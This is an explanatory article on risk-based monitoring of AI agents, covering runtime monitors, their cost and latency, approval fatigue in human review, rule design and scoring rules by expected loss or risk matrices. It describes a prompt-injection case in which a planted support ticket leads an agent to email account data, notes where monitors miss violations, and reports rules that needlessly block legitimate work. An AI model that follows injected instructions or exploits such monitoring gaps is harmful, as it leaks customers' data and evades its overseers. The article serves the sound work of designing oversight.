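# Using risk scores to decide what to monitor in AI agents

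## What it means to monitor AI agents by risk

Risk-based monitoring of AI agents means estimating in advance how much harm different kinds of agent behaviour could do, then checking the kinds with the highest estimates most closely. Organisations use it because they lack the resources to examine everything an agent does with equal care. The approach borrows from safety engineering and from controls on access to secret information. Researchers have mostly proposed designs for applying it to agents. They have published fewer measurements, and several of those come from companies that sell agents.

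### Agents, runs and rules

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool may let it search a database, send an email, issue a payment or run code. A run is one execution of a task, from request to finish. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a run as a sequence of steps that the model picks as it goes along. The same agent may take different steps on the same task, and a run may last for a handful of steps or thousands. A conventional workflow program calls its tools in a fixed order that somebody can review once before launch, but an agent has no such order.

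A rule is a stated limit on what an agent may do, and a violation is a breach of a rule during a run, whether or not anyone notices it. A runtime monitor is a check that reads the agent's actions while it runs or soon afterwards. It can be a few lines of code that compare an email address with a list, or a second language model that reads the run and gives a verdict. Enforcement is the system's response to the check, which may be to allow the action, hold it, ask a person, block it or stop the run. A check before the action can prevent a violation, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, while a check that reads the logs later can only record one. An organisation that rents an agent from a supplier may see only the logs.

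Suppose a customer-service agent has permission to read customer accounts and send email. It opens a support ticket in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send account details to an outside address (prompt injection). The agent looks up the account and sends the email. It does both every day for legitimate reasons, so a system that checks permissions one step at a time finds nothing wrong. The violation lies in the order of the steps and in what the agent carried from one to the other. Repeating a permitted action can do similar damage. In *RATION*, a system that adds up risk over a run, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent tricked into restarting a service until nobody can use it, though it has permission for every restart. To catch either problem, a monitor has to consider much of the run together.

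### What equal checking costs

The first cost of monitoring AI agents is recording what they do. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, imagine a bank whose agents verify new clients and pull their credit histories. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the logs become too expensive to keep and process, and that some of the data is held by other companies that do not share it. They give no figure for the cost, so the claim is hard to assess. They note that network engineers faced the same difficulty and settled for sampling traffic, for example one packet in a thousand.

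Figures do exist for checks by a second model. Such a monitor pays for the text it reads and the text it writes, both counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In simplified form, the formula in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) is

cost per run = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written).

Expensive models cost roughly ten times as much as cheap ones, but how much text the monitor rereads can affect the total cost just as much. In a run of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once, on its own, reads 10,000 tokens. One that rereads the run so far whenever a message arrives reads 105,000, but it can much more easily connect the account lookup with the email.

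The cost of monitoring depends on the monitor. The "over 20%" that Srikumar and Nguyen quote comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained to stop dangerous answers in chat. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Monitoring agents can cost far more than monitoring chat. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that reasons in writing before it judges each action. Even in its best case, the monitor used 4 to 8 times the computation of the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times where the agent was a "mixture of experts", a design that saves computation by using only part of the model for each token. When the monitor handled calls one at a time, each took 33 seconds. The agents took 5.8 to 30 seconds per turn, so a company that held every action for this check would more than double its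 customers' waiting time.

Some judges are faster. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model judge took 1.2 seconds per call, or 2.4 seconds for an average run with two actions to check. Code that doesn't use a language model is faster still. *NEXUS* (2026) reports that a structured monitor took a median of 0.205 milliseconds on 200 test cases, compared with about 1,200 milliseconds for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The structured monitor was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.881 compared with 0.956 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of real problems caught with the share of alarms that were justified.

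A monitor can be fast enough to run on everything an agent does and still catch very little. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that appears in none of the agent's sources. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per run, but in one configuration it did worse than withholding the same share of answers at random.

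The obvious compromise is to run a light check everywhere and a heavier one seldom. The full *Agent-Sentry* system calls its model judge on 3.1% of decisions, which cuts the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.073. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor to Anthropic's chat filters, passes about 5.5% of traffic from a light first check to a heavier second one. Its reported overhead of 3.5% is relative to the previous system's 23.7%, so it amounts to a little under 1% of the model's compute, which fits the "about 1%" in Srikumar and Nguyen's account. Both systems choose what to examine further based on what the first check finds during the run. A risk score fixed before the run determines which first checks exist and how readily they pass a case on.

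### The limits of human review

Human attention is the scarcest resource in monitoring, and people review less carefully when they are asked to review everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for users of its coding agent, Claude Code, no longer paying attention to what they approve after a long series of permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. Stronger evidence comes from a test in the same study, summarised by the software blog Hyrax, in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas an automatic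 classifier blocked 89% of the same commands throughout. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, so independent replication would be welcome.

Some independent evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study could not rule this out because it did not measure code quality.

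Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that reviewers have limited attention, so each routine request they review leaves less for the dangerous ones. A reviewer will read five requests, but by the three-hundredth will just click "approve". Reviewing everything equally therefore means reviewing the most dangerous requests badly. This failure, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation", can set in long before any visible accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global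 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a submission to a US government consultation, argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

### The a priori risk score

An organisation that monitors some things more closely than others needs a way to rank them, and at launch it has no incidents to rank by. It has to begin with an a priori risk score, which is a number or grade given to a rule, a behaviour or an agent before there is operating evidence about it. People use "risk score" to mean at least three different things, which are easy to confuse.

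A rule's risk score represents how much the organisation stands to lose from breaches of that rule, across all runs where one could occur. The score helps the organisation decide how much to check for those breaches.

A score for a single action applies to one step and can change during a run. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) suggest weights of 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer a system. They multiply the weight as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses any action that would add the third. The result is a penalty meant to steer the agent towards less powerful options. They note that it is neither a probability nor an estimate of loss, and they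 have not yet tested how well it works.

A risk score for a whole agent describes its deployment: what the agent can reach, how freely it acts and what work it does. Srikumar and Nguyen mean this kind of score when they want heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than for one that summarises meetings.

None of these can replace another. An agent with a modest overall score may have access to a tool that can destroy a database, and sending an email, which is usually low-risk, may break an organisation's most serious rule.

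### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have ranked failures in advance since the 1940s, when the United States armed forces developed failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to make munitions more reliable. The analyst goes through a design part by part, asks how each part could fail and what would follow, and ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. On an aircraft, a jammed landing gear ranks above a dead navigation light. The method applies imperfectly to AI agents because they have no equivalent of an aircraft's parts list. Nobody can write out every run an agent might take, so the nearest substitute is a set of rules.

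The other source is a December 2004 report by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, on why the military could not share secret information quickly enough. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes its central proposal, which is that the government should decide how many secret documents it can tolerate losing in a year, accept that the number is above zero, and widen access until the risk reaches that level. The panel objected to minimising risk as a goal, since only a complete halt to operations would bring it to zero. It also imagined a currency in which one token stood for the risk of giving an average person with a "Secret" clearance one day's on-screen access to one document.

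*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a report from IBM and the US Department of Defense, says that the panel did not explain how to calculate such a risk. It defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage, and divides the scale into bands. The system allows access in the lowest band, denies it in the highest, and allows it in between with precautions such as increased auditing. The score therefore determines how closely someone will look at an access as well as whether it is allowed. Cheng and colleagues admitted that their probabilities were guesses, but argued that every access policy is a guess, usually an unstated one.

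Du and colleagues say that most of this work was never put into practice, perhaps because simpler controls worked well enough for human employees. They expect that to change with agents, because agents act at machine speed and are not deterred by the prospect of punishment. Kaptein and colleagues apply JASON's tradeoff almost unchanged to a fleet of agents. They aim to get as much useful work as possible out of the agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that break a rule below a fixed budget. Their proposal is also conceptual, with no implementation or experiments.

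### The cycle, and an example

Risk-based monitoring is a cycle. The organisation scores its rules, allocates monitoring effort according to the scores, and observes what the agents do. It then checks the scores against its observations, revises them and reallocates effort. The observations have to include incidents, which are violations or other agent behaviour that caused harm and entered the record, and near misses, where a monitor blocked the violation or luck prevented the harm. They also have to include random audits, which are full reviews of runs chosen at random regardless of score. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do is no substitute for monitoring, because restrictions only work for failures somebody has predicted. A priori scores have the same weakness, and an organisation that monitors only what its scores rank as risky will seldom find out that the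 scores were wrong.

An invented example shows the scale of the task. A retailer's customer-service agent completes 10,000 runs a month under five rules:

- **Customer data:** do not disclose a customer's data to anyone else.
- **Refunds:** do not pay a refund above the set limit without a person's approval.
- **Deletion:** do not delete customer records.
- **Identity checks:** confirm who the customer is before discussing or changing an account.
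- **Tone:** stay polite.

Checking 10,000 runs a month against five rules takes 50,000 checks. A reviewer who gave each run one minute would need about 167 hours, roughly a full-time month, and would spend as much time checking for rudeness as for leaked data. The rules also differ in what a monitor must read. A line of code can stop a deletion by looking at one tool call. The planted support ticket would lead to a breach of the customer data rule, and a monitor has to read the lookup and the email together to catch it.

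## Choosing the rules and behaviours to score

A priori scoring begins with a list of the rules and harmful behaviours to score. Much of the list can be taken from laws, company policies and the settings of the agent's tools. Hazard analysis, the engineering practice of working out in advance how a system could cause harm, finds some of what these sources leave out. At this stage the organisation only identifies what could happen. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call each possibility a failure mode and reserve "risk" for a failure mode considered together with its likelihood and severity.

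### Gathering the rules that already exist

Laws usually state duties too broadly for a monitor to check, so somebody has to translate them into specific rules. Kaptein and colleagues do this for the EU AI Act. They turn Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system and intervene, into a pause for a person's approval. They meet the documentation duties in Articles 13 and 16 by checking that each agent has a recorded purpose, risk class and owner. They expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

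Company policies are closer to usable rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated into code the written policies of an airline and a shop from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. The code refused actions for reasons including missing verification, missing consent and wrong refund details. The retailer's rules on identity checks and refunds are of this kind.

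Tool permissions contain rules too. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, decides whether to allow an action, ask the user or refuse. It combines built-in safety checks, limits for the run, the user's rules, the current permission mode and each tool's default settings. Reviewing the permissions also reveals things the agent can do that no rule covers. The organisation can then write a rule or remove the tool, which is often easier.

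### Finding harmful behaviours that no rule covers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods of hazard analysis, including fault trees and failure mode analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits agents better than methods that examine each part separately, because it looks for harm from interactions between parts, even when each part may be working as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real systems.

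*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents with tools. In its example, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar leaks private information, although no tool malfunctions and nobody attacks the agent. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for.

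In this method, the analyst first identifies the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then restates each value as a possible loss. The analyst then works out which behaviours could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements for those.

For the retailer's agent, the people affected include the customer in the conversation, the other customers in the database and the retailer itself. Customers value their privacy and want back any money they are owed, so the losses include leaked data and a refund that never comes. The retailer stands to lose money on refunds it did not owe. To find the behaviours behind these losses, the analyst can take each action the agent controls and go through the four types of hazardous control action that Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists. Here they are for paying a refund:

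| How the action goes wrong | What the agent might do | Does one of the five rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it when it should | Never refunds a customer who returned a faulty kettle | No |
| The agent takes it when it should not | Pays a large refund without approval | Yes, the refund rule |
| The agent takes it too early or too late | Pays before the returned goods arrive | No |
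| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | Keeps paying small refunds on the same order, each below the limit | Not as written |

The retailer can deal with the repeated small refunds by applying its limit to the total refunded on an order, which keeps the list at five rules. It may decide that early and missing refunds do not justify their own rules, but they should still be listed as behaviours so that whoever reads complaints and random audits knows to look for them. The analyst then does the same for sending email, changing accounts and deleting records.

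The analysis should also cover the monitoring system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analysis. Most of the hazards it describes were in the system around the model, such as the tool failing to log a model call or emailing a report with unresolved validation errors. Unlogged calls matter here because a monitor that relies on logs will miss them.

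There is little evidence that hazard analysis works for agents. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an email. With rules, it found no leak, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This shows the rules stop the hazards on the list, but the list may be incomplete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which used a language model to draft scenarios, warns that doing so can skew which scenarios people consider, and treats its results as candidates.

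### Choosing the unit

A rule can concern a single action or something larger. The difference determines what information a monitor needs and when it can run the check. These examples come from Kaptein and colleagues:

| What the rule concerns | Example | What the check needs | Possible before the run starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The agent's definition must match its registered version | The agent's record | Yes |
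| One action | The agent may use only the tools on its allowed list | The agent's identity and the type of action | Partly: the list is fixed in advance, but the check happens at each call |
| A running total | A run may not exceed a maximum number of steps | The number of steps so far | No |
| A sequence of steps | A check for personal data must come before any access to it | The earlier steps and the proposed one | No |
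| Several agents | An agent that has seen data from one side of an information barrier may not act on the other side | A record shared by all the agents | No |

Two agents can together breach an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders, even if neither breaks a rule on its own. Kaptein and colleagues list only three of their eight example rules as checkable before a run: those on the agent's definition, its documentation and its permitted working hours. The last of these is doubtful, because a run that starts just before the permitted hours end can continue past them.

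For most rules, Kaptein and colleagues say, the monitor can check a sequence without rereading the run. It keeps a short record that it updates at each step, such as the most sensitive data the agent has seen and whether a person has given approval. This works for the retailer's refund rule, which needs a total per order and a note of any approval. It works less well for the customer data rule, because the monitor may have to read an email to know whose details are in it.

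The unit also determines how to count violations. The retailer treats each run as either keeping or breaking a rule, so an email that exposes three customers is one violation with a larger loss. Counting it as three violations would also be reasonable, but the retailer must use the same method to estimate violations and to record them.

Some failures do not show up in any single run. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 220 runs of an agent system that audits financial documents. Monitors that looked within a run produced many minor findings. Monitors that compared runs produced fewer findings, but rated 24% of them "critical", the second-highest of four grades. A third kind of monitor checked how the parts of the system fitted together and found the same fault in every run. Some of the documents contained planted errors,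 but the monitors could not distinguish those runs from runs without planted errors. The test used an artificial system with known faults, so the proportions may not carry over to other systems.

Organisations with several agents have more failure modes to list. Reid and colleagues describe six that arise between agents, including agents reinforcing one another's mistakes and agents built on similar models all failing on the same input. A single agent and its monitor could also fail on the same input if they use the same model.

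### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce some rules while the agent runs, but others are better left to a later review. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a test for telling them apart. A rule is a strong candidate for enforcement during the run only if it meets four conditions:

- The monitor can observe the event before it takes effect.
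- The rule is definite enough to give a clear decision.
- The organisation can tolerate the interruption.
- A later review would come too late.

The retailer's refund rule meets the criteria. The payment request includes the amount before any money moves, and a program can add up the refunds on that order, compare the total with the limit and check for an approval. Only large refunds have to wait, and money is hard to recover once it has been sent. Koch reaches the same conclusion about a purchasing agent that must get approval for orders above 5,000 euros.

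The tone rule fails because whether a reply is polite is often a matter of opinion, even though a monitor can read it before the agent sends it. Checking every reply first would also slow down every conversation, and the retailer can apologise afterwards for a rude one. Koch's own example of a requirement that fails is that a purchasing agent rank suppliers fairly. He leaves that to design, periodic audits and human review.

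A rule that fails the test stays on the list and still needs a score, but its score determines how many finished runs someone reviews. Many rules will neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. A breach of the customer data rule, for example, is urgent and visible before the email goes out, but deciding whether the recipient is entitled to the data can take judgement. Koch would send ambiguous, high-impact cases to a person, which is practical for the retailer only if there are few of them. He describes his criteria as heuristic and has not tested them on a working agent.

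The test draws on an older theory of what monitors can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explains that monitors of ordinary programs can enforce safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. A rule that the agent must pay a refund is different, because blocking actions cannot make the agent pay. Doshi and colleagues therefore include a list of required actions, such as emailing every attendee after moving a meeting. The theory also fits agents less well because a monitor may misjudge what it reads and some actions cannot be undone.

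### Broad rules and narrow rules

The length of the list depends on how much each rule covers. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a language in which each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. They wrote 25 rules for 750 risky test cases involving an agent that runs code, an average of 30 cases per rule. An agent controlling a robot arm needed 12 rules for 250 cases, and a self-driving system needed 6 rules for 8 cases.

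The figure of 30 is less impressive than it looks because the test set has 25 categories with 30 cases each, so writing one rule per category automatically produces that average. Adding up the published results shows that the agent tried to run code in only 422 of the 750 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those attempts, and reviewers judged 58 of the flagged attempts harmless. All 58 were in four categories, where every flag was a false alarm.

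In the robot results, one broad rule, against pouring liquid onto anything that should not get wet, covered 96 of the 250 cases. If the rules did not overlap, the other eleven covered an average of 14 each. The pouring rule covered so many cases because they shared a cause of harm, which a program could check by looking at what the liquid would be poured onto.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned written policies into automatic checks. Three rules were enough to deal with nine kinds of attack on a banking agent, because one rule dealt with seven of them. That rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. As a result, it also refused a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. With no attack under way, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the checks and 79.2% without them, but the test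 had only 16 tasks and the difference could be due to chance.

Narrow rules miss cases they should cover. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, some of the rules protected only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples and not similar ones.

Evidence accumulates faster for a broad rule than for a narrow one, but a broad rule's single score averages over different harms. The retailer's customer data rule, for example, covers both disclosing one delivery date and disclosing the whole customer list. It makes sense to split a rule when the possible losses differ greatly or when the parts need different checks, and otherwise to leave it whole. This is a judgement, since neither set of experiments tested where to divide a rule for scoring.

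### Common mistakes

Rules that look sensible often fail as checks. In *NOMOS*, a language model drafted rules from the τ²-bench policies, and 36.7% of the airline drafts and 13.2% of the retail drafts had structural defects that stopped them from working. The model was fairly small, but a leading model made some of the same errors. The rates need independent confirmation because the researchers work for a company and wrote the software that finds these defects.

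**Vague rules** cause false alarms or lead reviewers to disagree about the same run. Wang and colleagues gave o1 the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) argues that fixed rules are often too rigid or too vague to account for context. The rule "Stay polite" will be too vague until the retailer adds examples of what counts as rude.

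**Rules that block the steps needed to satisfy them** stop legitimate work immediately. One draft rule in *NOMOS* required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. This blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could continue. Another required the user's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

**Overlapping rules** repeatedly trigger alerts together. An agent that emails account details to a stranger may break both the customer data rule and the identity rule. If a retailer enters the full loss under each rule, it will count the loss twice and overspend on both. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that several low scores can combine to block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

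**Rules that need data missing from the log** tend to fire on every run or on none. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes automatically written checks that have no access to the conversation, so they cannot determine whether the agent followed the required procedure. Another system it discusses searches messages for listed keywords and fails when someone phrases the same thing differently. The retailer's identity rule lacks the data it needs if the agent confirms identity by asking questions in the chat but the log records only tool calls. A rule may also never fire because no run breaks it, so the retailer should first check that the log contains the data the rule needs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) adds that rules about the order of steps can require information from well before the action a monitor guards.

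An organisation can catch some of these mistakes before launch by replaying the rules over old runs. Yu and colleagues did this with runs of an unguarded agent and looked for any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in runs that succeeded. They found one that would have refused 95.9%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a similar trial in live use, in which new rules flag actions but do not block them. Both methods are good at exposing rules that are too strict, but to find a rule that misses violations, somebody has to read the runs it did not flag.

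## Scoring each rule by likelihood and severity

The risk of a rule depends on how often the agent breaks it and how much harm each violation does. An organisation can estimate the number of violations per month and the dollar loss from each, then multiply them to get an expected loss. It can also grade frequency and harm on a short scale and look up the result in a table called a risk matrix. A third method multiplies grades for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number. Expected loss suits monitoring best, because multiplied grades can put rules in the wrong order. Grading is quicker, though, and for a new agent every method relies partly on guesses.

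### Expected loss

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula for the total risk of a system. Multiply the yearly frequency of each harmful event, f, by its consequence, c, and add up the results:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each rule an organisation scores contributes one term to the sum. The retailer picks a period, here a month, in which its agent completes 10,000 runs. For each rule, it estimates how many of those runs will break the rule, including violations nobody notices. It then estimates the average loss per violation, counting harmless violations as zero, and multiplies the two numbers.

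| Rule | Violations per 10,000 runs | Average loss per violation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Identity checks | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Refunds | 30 | $400 | $12,000 |
| Deletion | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tone | 500 | $5 | $2,500 |

The customer data rule accounts for half of the $79,500 total. The tone rule accounts for nine in ten violations but only 3% of the loss. Since the results are in dollars, the retailer can also compare them with the price of a monitor, which it cannot do with a grade.

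The harm from a violation can be hard to price. The retailer knows what it loses on a refund, but there is no obvious price for the harm to a customer whose violent former partner gets their address. If the retailer counts only its own costs, such as fines and staff time, it will score the customer data rule too low. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their guidance because it depends so much on the deployment.

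An average can also make a rare, very large loss hard to see. Ninety-nine leaks costing $1,000 each and one costing $1.9 million average about $20,000, the same as a hundred leaks costing $20,000 each. A retailer that could survive a series of $20,000 leaks might not survive a single $1.9 million leak. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events the industry considers unacceptable. The retailer could do the same by limiting how many customer records the agent can open in a run, whatever the expected loss.

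### The risk matrix

A risk matrix replaces the estimates with grades. The organisation divides likelihood and severity into a few bands each, grades each rule by the bands it falls in, and reads the risk from the cell where the two grades meet. Depending on the matrix, the cell contains a word, a colour or the product of the two grades.

A widely used severity scale comes from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It has four levels, which Boston and colleagues adapted to failures of AI agents as follows:

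| Level | Meaning for an agent system |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process, and automated work has to stop |
| Critical | The results are materially wrong, or the agent misses something significant |
| Marginal | The results are worse than they should be but still usable |
| Negligible | The failure has little effect on operations |

The original standard describes severity partly in dollars, and its 2012 revision raised the amounts. An organisation with smaller losses has to set its own bands, since amounts chosen for weapons programmes would put nearly everything a shop's agent could do at the bottom of the scale. The retailer uses five grades:

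| Grade | Likelihood: violations per 10,000 runs | Severity: loss per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 2 | Up to $10 |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | Over $10, up to $100 |
| 3 | 10 to 99 | Over $100, up to $1,000 |
| 4 | 100 to 499 | Over $1,000, up to $10,000 |
| 5 | 500 or more | Over $10,000 |

Applying these bands to the retailer's estimates and multiplying the grades gives:

| Rule | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Expected loss |
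|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | 2 | 5 | 10 | $40,000 |
| Identity checks | 3 | 3 | 9 | $20,000 |
| Refunds | 3 | 3 | 9 | $12,000 |
| Tone | 5 | 1 | 5 | $2,500 |
| Deletion | 1 | 4 | 4 | $5,000 |

The matrix orders eight of the ten pairs of rules correctly. It ranks the tone rule above the deletion rule, even though deletion has twice the expected loss. It also gives refunds and identity checks the same rank, though their expected losses differ by $8,000 a month.

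### What goes wrong when grades are multiplied

Grades show only order. On the retailer's scale, a severity of 4 may be 100 times as bad as a severity of 2, rather than twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet people readily multiply the numbers assigned to them.

Each band also covers a wide range. A rule with a 3 for both likelihood and severity would score 9 whether its expected loss was just over $1,000 or nearly $100,000. Small differences at the edge of a band can also change the ranking. The average identity violation costs exactly $1,000, the top of grade 3. At $1,001, its severity would be 4 and its score 12, which would move it above the customer data rule. Krisper finds a similar problem in the car industry's hazard analysis, where lowering one borderline grade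 can halve the cost of developing a product.

Krisper borrows an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. An older edition of the military standard would arguably put both in its highest frequency band, so the ten-pound spill would rank higher. But the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

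*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and can then rank risks less accurately than chance would.

The retailer's rules follow this pattern almost perfectly. Violations become less frequent and cause larger losses as we move from tone, through refunds and identity checks, to the two rarest violations. Only customer data and deletion are out of order. Other agents probably show the same pattern, since an organisation is unlikely to launch an agent that often does something disastrous.

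Adding the grades is a little more defensible, because it roughly corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities when each band is ten times as wide as the one below. The retailer's severity bands have this form, but its likelihood bands don't. The sums are 7 for customer data, 6 for identity checks, refunds and tone, and 5 for deletion. Tone still outranks deletion, and it now ties with identity checks and refunds, which matter far more.

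### The risk priority number and its replacement

Failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method for ranking possible failures, traditionally adds a third grade for detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains the calculation. The analyst grades severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 using published tables, then multiplies the grades:

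risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection grade means the failure is hard to detect. The resulting score lies between 1 and 1,000, and engineers work down from the highest score until they run out of time or money.

The method treats the three grades as equally important, so very different failures can get the same number. In Barsalou's example, a life-threatening failure has grades of 10, 6 and 2, with the 2 reflecting that the factory is very good at catching it. A defect that customers hardly notice has grades of 2, 6 and 10, because the factory rarely catches it, and it also scores 120. Engineers knew about this problem, and according to Quality Digest, earlier practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its number.

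The detection grade causes another problem when an organisation uses the score to decide what to monitor. Suppose a retailer installs a good monitor for data leaks. Leaks become easier to detect, so the risk priority number falls and the rule against leaks appears to need less monitoring. If the retailer then removes the monitor, the number rises again. Krisper makes the related objection that being able to detect a hazard does not make it less severe. An organisation can avoid this problem by estimating likelihood and loss as they would be without the monitors under consideration, and recording separately how well each monitor detects violations. Boston and colleagues drop detection from their score and use the breadth of a failure's impact instead.

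The car industry has moved away from the risk priority number. A joint handbook by the American and German industry associations, published in 2019, replaced it with Action Priority, as the German association's VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. Action Priority uses the same three grades but does not multiply them. The analyst looks up the combination in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and reads off a priority:

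- **High:** the team must improve the design or process, or record a strong justification for leaving it alone.
- **Medium:** the team should do one or the other.
- **Low:** the team need not act.

The life-threatening failure in Barsalou's example gets a high priority and the trivial one gets a low priority. These are priorities for action and do not measure risk, so an organisation cannot add them up or compare them with a cost. A 2021 standard from the engineering body SAE still allows organisations to use either the old number or the priorities.

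Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of grades to see whether the new method saves work. Acting on high and medium priorities required about as many actions as acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more, while acting only on high priorities required fewer. The main benefit of switching therefore seems to be that engineers work on different failures, although random combinations may not resemble those in a real factory.

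### When grades are good enough

Defenders of grades reply that grading is quick and needs no data. A group can grade a list of rules in an afternoon, and may learn more from the discussion than from the grades. Krisper, who wants to abandon risk matrices, acknowledges that people recommend them most when data are scarce. Data are usually scarce for a new AI agent. Gutfraind and Bier argue that probabilities are impractical for many systems built on language models, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong and attackers adapt to defences. They recommend starting with qualitative methods and gradually moving to estimated frequencies as data arrive.

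The reply is weaker for a list of specific rules than for AI risk in general. Someone who gives deletion a likelihood grade of 1 must believe that it will happen fewer than twice in 10,000 runs. That belief is a numerical estimate, and the grade discards some of its detail. If the group can choose a band, it can write down the ends of the band and multiply those instead.

Cox and Krisper's case against matrices is mathematical. Cox notes that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions, and neither he nor Krisper compares matrices with expected loss on AI agents. An expected loss based on poor guesses could order the rules as badly as a matrix. The practical advantage of expected loss is that the organisation can later check an estimate such as "two violations per 10,000 runs" against what happened, which it can't do with a product of 10.

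Grades are still useful for harms that an organisation cannot reasonably price, and for sorting a long list of rules before making estimates for those near the top. In both cases, looking up the pair of grades in a table that gives priority to severity is safer than multiplying them.

### Where the likelihoods come from

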